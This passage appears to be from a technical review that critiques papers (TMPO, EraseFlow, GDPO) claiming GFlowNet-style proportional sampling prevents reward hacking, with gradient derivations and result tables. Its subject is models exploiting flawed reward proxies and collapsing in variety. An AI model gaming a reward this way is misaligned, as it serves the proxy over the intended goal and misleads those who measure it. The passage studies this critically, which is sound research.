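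In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call reward maximization the root cause of reward hacking in image models. They define reward hacking to include both loss of variety and exploitation of unreliable rewards, but their toy experiment tests only for loss of variety. GRPO collapsed onto one of several rewarded regions even with a KL penalty, while TMPO covered them all. None of the regions had a misleadingly high reward that a model could exploit.

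TMPO generates 27 images for each prompt. The denoising process branches three ways at three points, so the images share some of the computation. It then compares two sets of shares within the group:

- The target share of an image is exp(βr), divided by the sum of exp(βr) over the group.
- The model's share is the probability of the image's denoising trajectory, divided by the sum of those probabilities over the group.

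The push on each image is the logarithm of the ratio of its target share to its model share. Both shares are computed within the group, so Z cancels.

Suppose a group has three images with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and β = 2. The target shares are about 49%, 41% and 10%. If the model's shares are 80%, 15% and 5%, the pushes are −0.48, 0.99 and 0.69. The highest-scoring image becomes less likely because its share is already above its target. GRPO uses only the scores, so its pushes would be 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40.

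Li and colleagues claim that this objective inherits the mode-covering property of forward KL. But TMPO averages over its own samples and weights them by the logarithm of target over model probability, which is the weight for reverse KL. The weight for forward KL would be the ratio itself, minus 1. The push on an image grows without limit as its model share approaches zero, but only if the image is in the group, so an image that the model never generates produces no push.

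Using trajectory probabilities to detect repetition has a more basic problem. At each branch, the method adds random noise drawn at a fixed scale, so the probability of a newly sampled image's trajectory depends only on how large the drawn noise was, not on what the image shows. Even if 26 of the 27 images are near-copies, each has its own trajectory with about the same probability, so the objective doesn't treat them as repetitions.

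The effect on the average gradient can be worked out with the identity used earlier for trajectory balance. If P(τ) is the probability of a trajectory, then

Σ P(τ) × log P(τ) × ∇ log P(τ) = ∇ Σ P(τ) log P(τ) = 0

The last step holds because the noise has a fixed size, so the average of log P(τ) is the same whatever the network has learned. In the first update on new samples, the only part that depends on the model's probabilities therefore averages out, apart from small effects of normalizing within the group. The rest of the update moves the model towards higher reward, as in ordinary maximization. Li and colleagues present the objective as preserving variety without a KL penalty, but their training procedure adds one, which is the more likely source of any proportional target.

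### TMPO on rewards it wasn't trained on

TMPO still comes closer to the required test than the other image studies do, because Li and colleagues measured both variety and several independent rewards. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an image model, on one reward at a time and then scored its images with three models of human preferences. The table compares TMPO with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image models. The text-rendering reward measures how accurately a text-recognition program can read the requested words in the image.

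| Training reward | Method | Training reward reached | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Before training | 0.647 | 0.301 | 1.099 | 22.30 | 0.211 |
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.943 | 0.285 | 1.078 | 22.10 | 0.201 |
| GenEval | TMPO | 0.949 | 0.306 | 1.159 | 22.90 | 0.247 |
| Text rendering | Before training | 0.591 | 0.292 | 1.121 | 21.97 | 0.215 |
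| Text rendering | Flow-GRPO | 0.940 | 0.291 | 1.100 | 21.37 | 0.208 |
| Text rendering | TMPO | 0.935 | 0.310 | 1.111 | 22.31 | 0.241 |
| PickScore | Before training | 22.60 | 0.310 | 1.119 | – | 0.214 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 24.21 | 0.377 | 1.600 | – | 0.209 |
| PickScore | TMPO | 24.28 | 0.373 | 1.610 | – | 0.252 |

On GenEval and text rendering, TMPO and Flow-GRPO reached almost the same training reward, but TMPO scored higher on all three independent rewards. Flow-GRPO scored below the untrained model on all three. We would expect this if TMPO exploited the training reward less.

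However, this evidence is weaker than it appears. According to the table's caption, the preference scores all come from the same prompts, so the untrained model should score about the same each time. Instead, its PickScore ranges from 21.97 to 22.60, a difference of 0.63. TMPO's leads over Flow-GRPO, 0.80 and 0.94, aren't much larger. Li and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across repeated runs.

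No method was clearly best when trained on PickScore. Flow-GRPO did better on HPS-v2.1, and another version of GRPO had the highest ImageReward. Both independent rewards rose sharply with every method, so there was little sign of over-optimization to prevent. The three preference models were also trained on similar human judgements and may share errors. When Li and colleagues repeated the PickScore experiment on a different image model, TMPO scored highest on every measure, but only by a small margin on the independent rewards.

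The baselines' KL penalties had a fixed weight of 0.03 or 0.04, and Li and colleagues don't report trying others. TMPO's learning rate was also lower than the baselines' on GenEval and text rendering, which could have limited its drift. GRPO divides its scores by their standard deviation within the group, so its updates stay large even when all the images score nearly the same, whereas TMPO's updates shrink. Any of these differences could explain TMPO's better independent scores. The ablations don't include the most useful comparison, which would replace TMPO's update with GRPO's and leave everything else unchanged.

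The headline claim of 9.1% more diversity matches TMPO's average lead over the best alternative in each of the three tasks. The lead was only 4% on GenEval and 6% on text rendering, where the best alternative was GARDO, a maximizer that gives extra weight to unusual images. The lead was 18% on PickScore, where the best alternative was the untrained model. GARDO's results suggest that a maximizer can preserve much of the variety if it rewards variety directly.

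### EraseFlow

*EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) states that GFlowNets avoid reward hacking because they give higher probability to paths that lead to high rewards. This doesn't follow, since paths that exploit a flaw in the reward also lead to high rewards. The paper's main experiments can't test the claim, because its method gives every training example the same reward.

EraseFlow makes an image model forget a concept such as nudity. It generates images from a safe prompt, such as "fully dressed person", and uses trajectory balance to train the model to follow the same denoising trajectories when given an unsafe one. Kusumba and colleagues chose a constant reward partly to avoid reward models that a sampler could exploit, which suggests they did not consider GFlowNets immune to this problem.

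Two GFlowNets were tested with a reward model that compares how well an image matches the safe and unsafe prompts. The table shows the percentage of prompts from three test sets that still produced nudity.

| Method | I2P | Ring-a-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed balance with a reward model | 8.3% | 6.4% | 14.1% |
| Trajectory balance with a reward model | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| EraseFlow, constant reward | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

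With detailed balance, training became unstable and the model eventually collapsed, losing much of what it had learned. This may have been a training failure rather than reward hacking, but it shows that a GFlowNet objective doesn't guarantee a stable result. Trajectory balance with a reward model worked about as well as the constant reward. The experiment didn't include a maximizer trained on the same reward model, so we can't tell whether proportional sampling made a difference.

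EraseFlow also departs from the theory in its sensitivity to the size of the constant reward. Multiplying every reward by the same number should change only Z, not the sampler, but erasure was poor when the logarithm of the constant was 1 or less and much better between 2 and 3. Training lasts only 20 iterations, so the estimate of Z probably has no time to adjust. EraseFlow's success at removing concepts is therefore not evidence about what happens when a sampler matches a flawed reward.

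### Preference data for language models

In *GDPO*, Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) applied a GFlowNet objective to human preferences between pairs of answers. The usual method for such data, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a language model to favour the preferred answer without a separate reward model. Kwon and colleagues argue that DPO overfits the preference data and can reproduce its biases. They report that GDPO's answers on dialogue and summarization were far more varied than those of other methods and "still relatively aligned with human values".

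That wording suggests that the extra variety may have lowered quality somewhat. The experiment measured variety and agreement with human preferences, but it didn't compare the methods' true quality at equal proxy reward. DPO's derivation also starts from the KL-penalized objective, which already has a proportional target, so DPO is not a pure maximizer. Any advantage of GDPO may therefore come from how it fits the data.

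FlowRL and GFlowRL don't fill this gap, because they were tested mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and the reward can differ less from true quality. Two experiments described earlier come closer, although neither trained a flow network. MARA beat GRPO when scored by a reward model not used in training, but MARA's target isn't proportional to the original reward.

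In a language model test, Laidlaw and colleagues compared a KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, whose optimum is close to plain proportional sampling. The two gave almost the same true quality. Having a well-tuned penalty mattered far more than choosing between the two.
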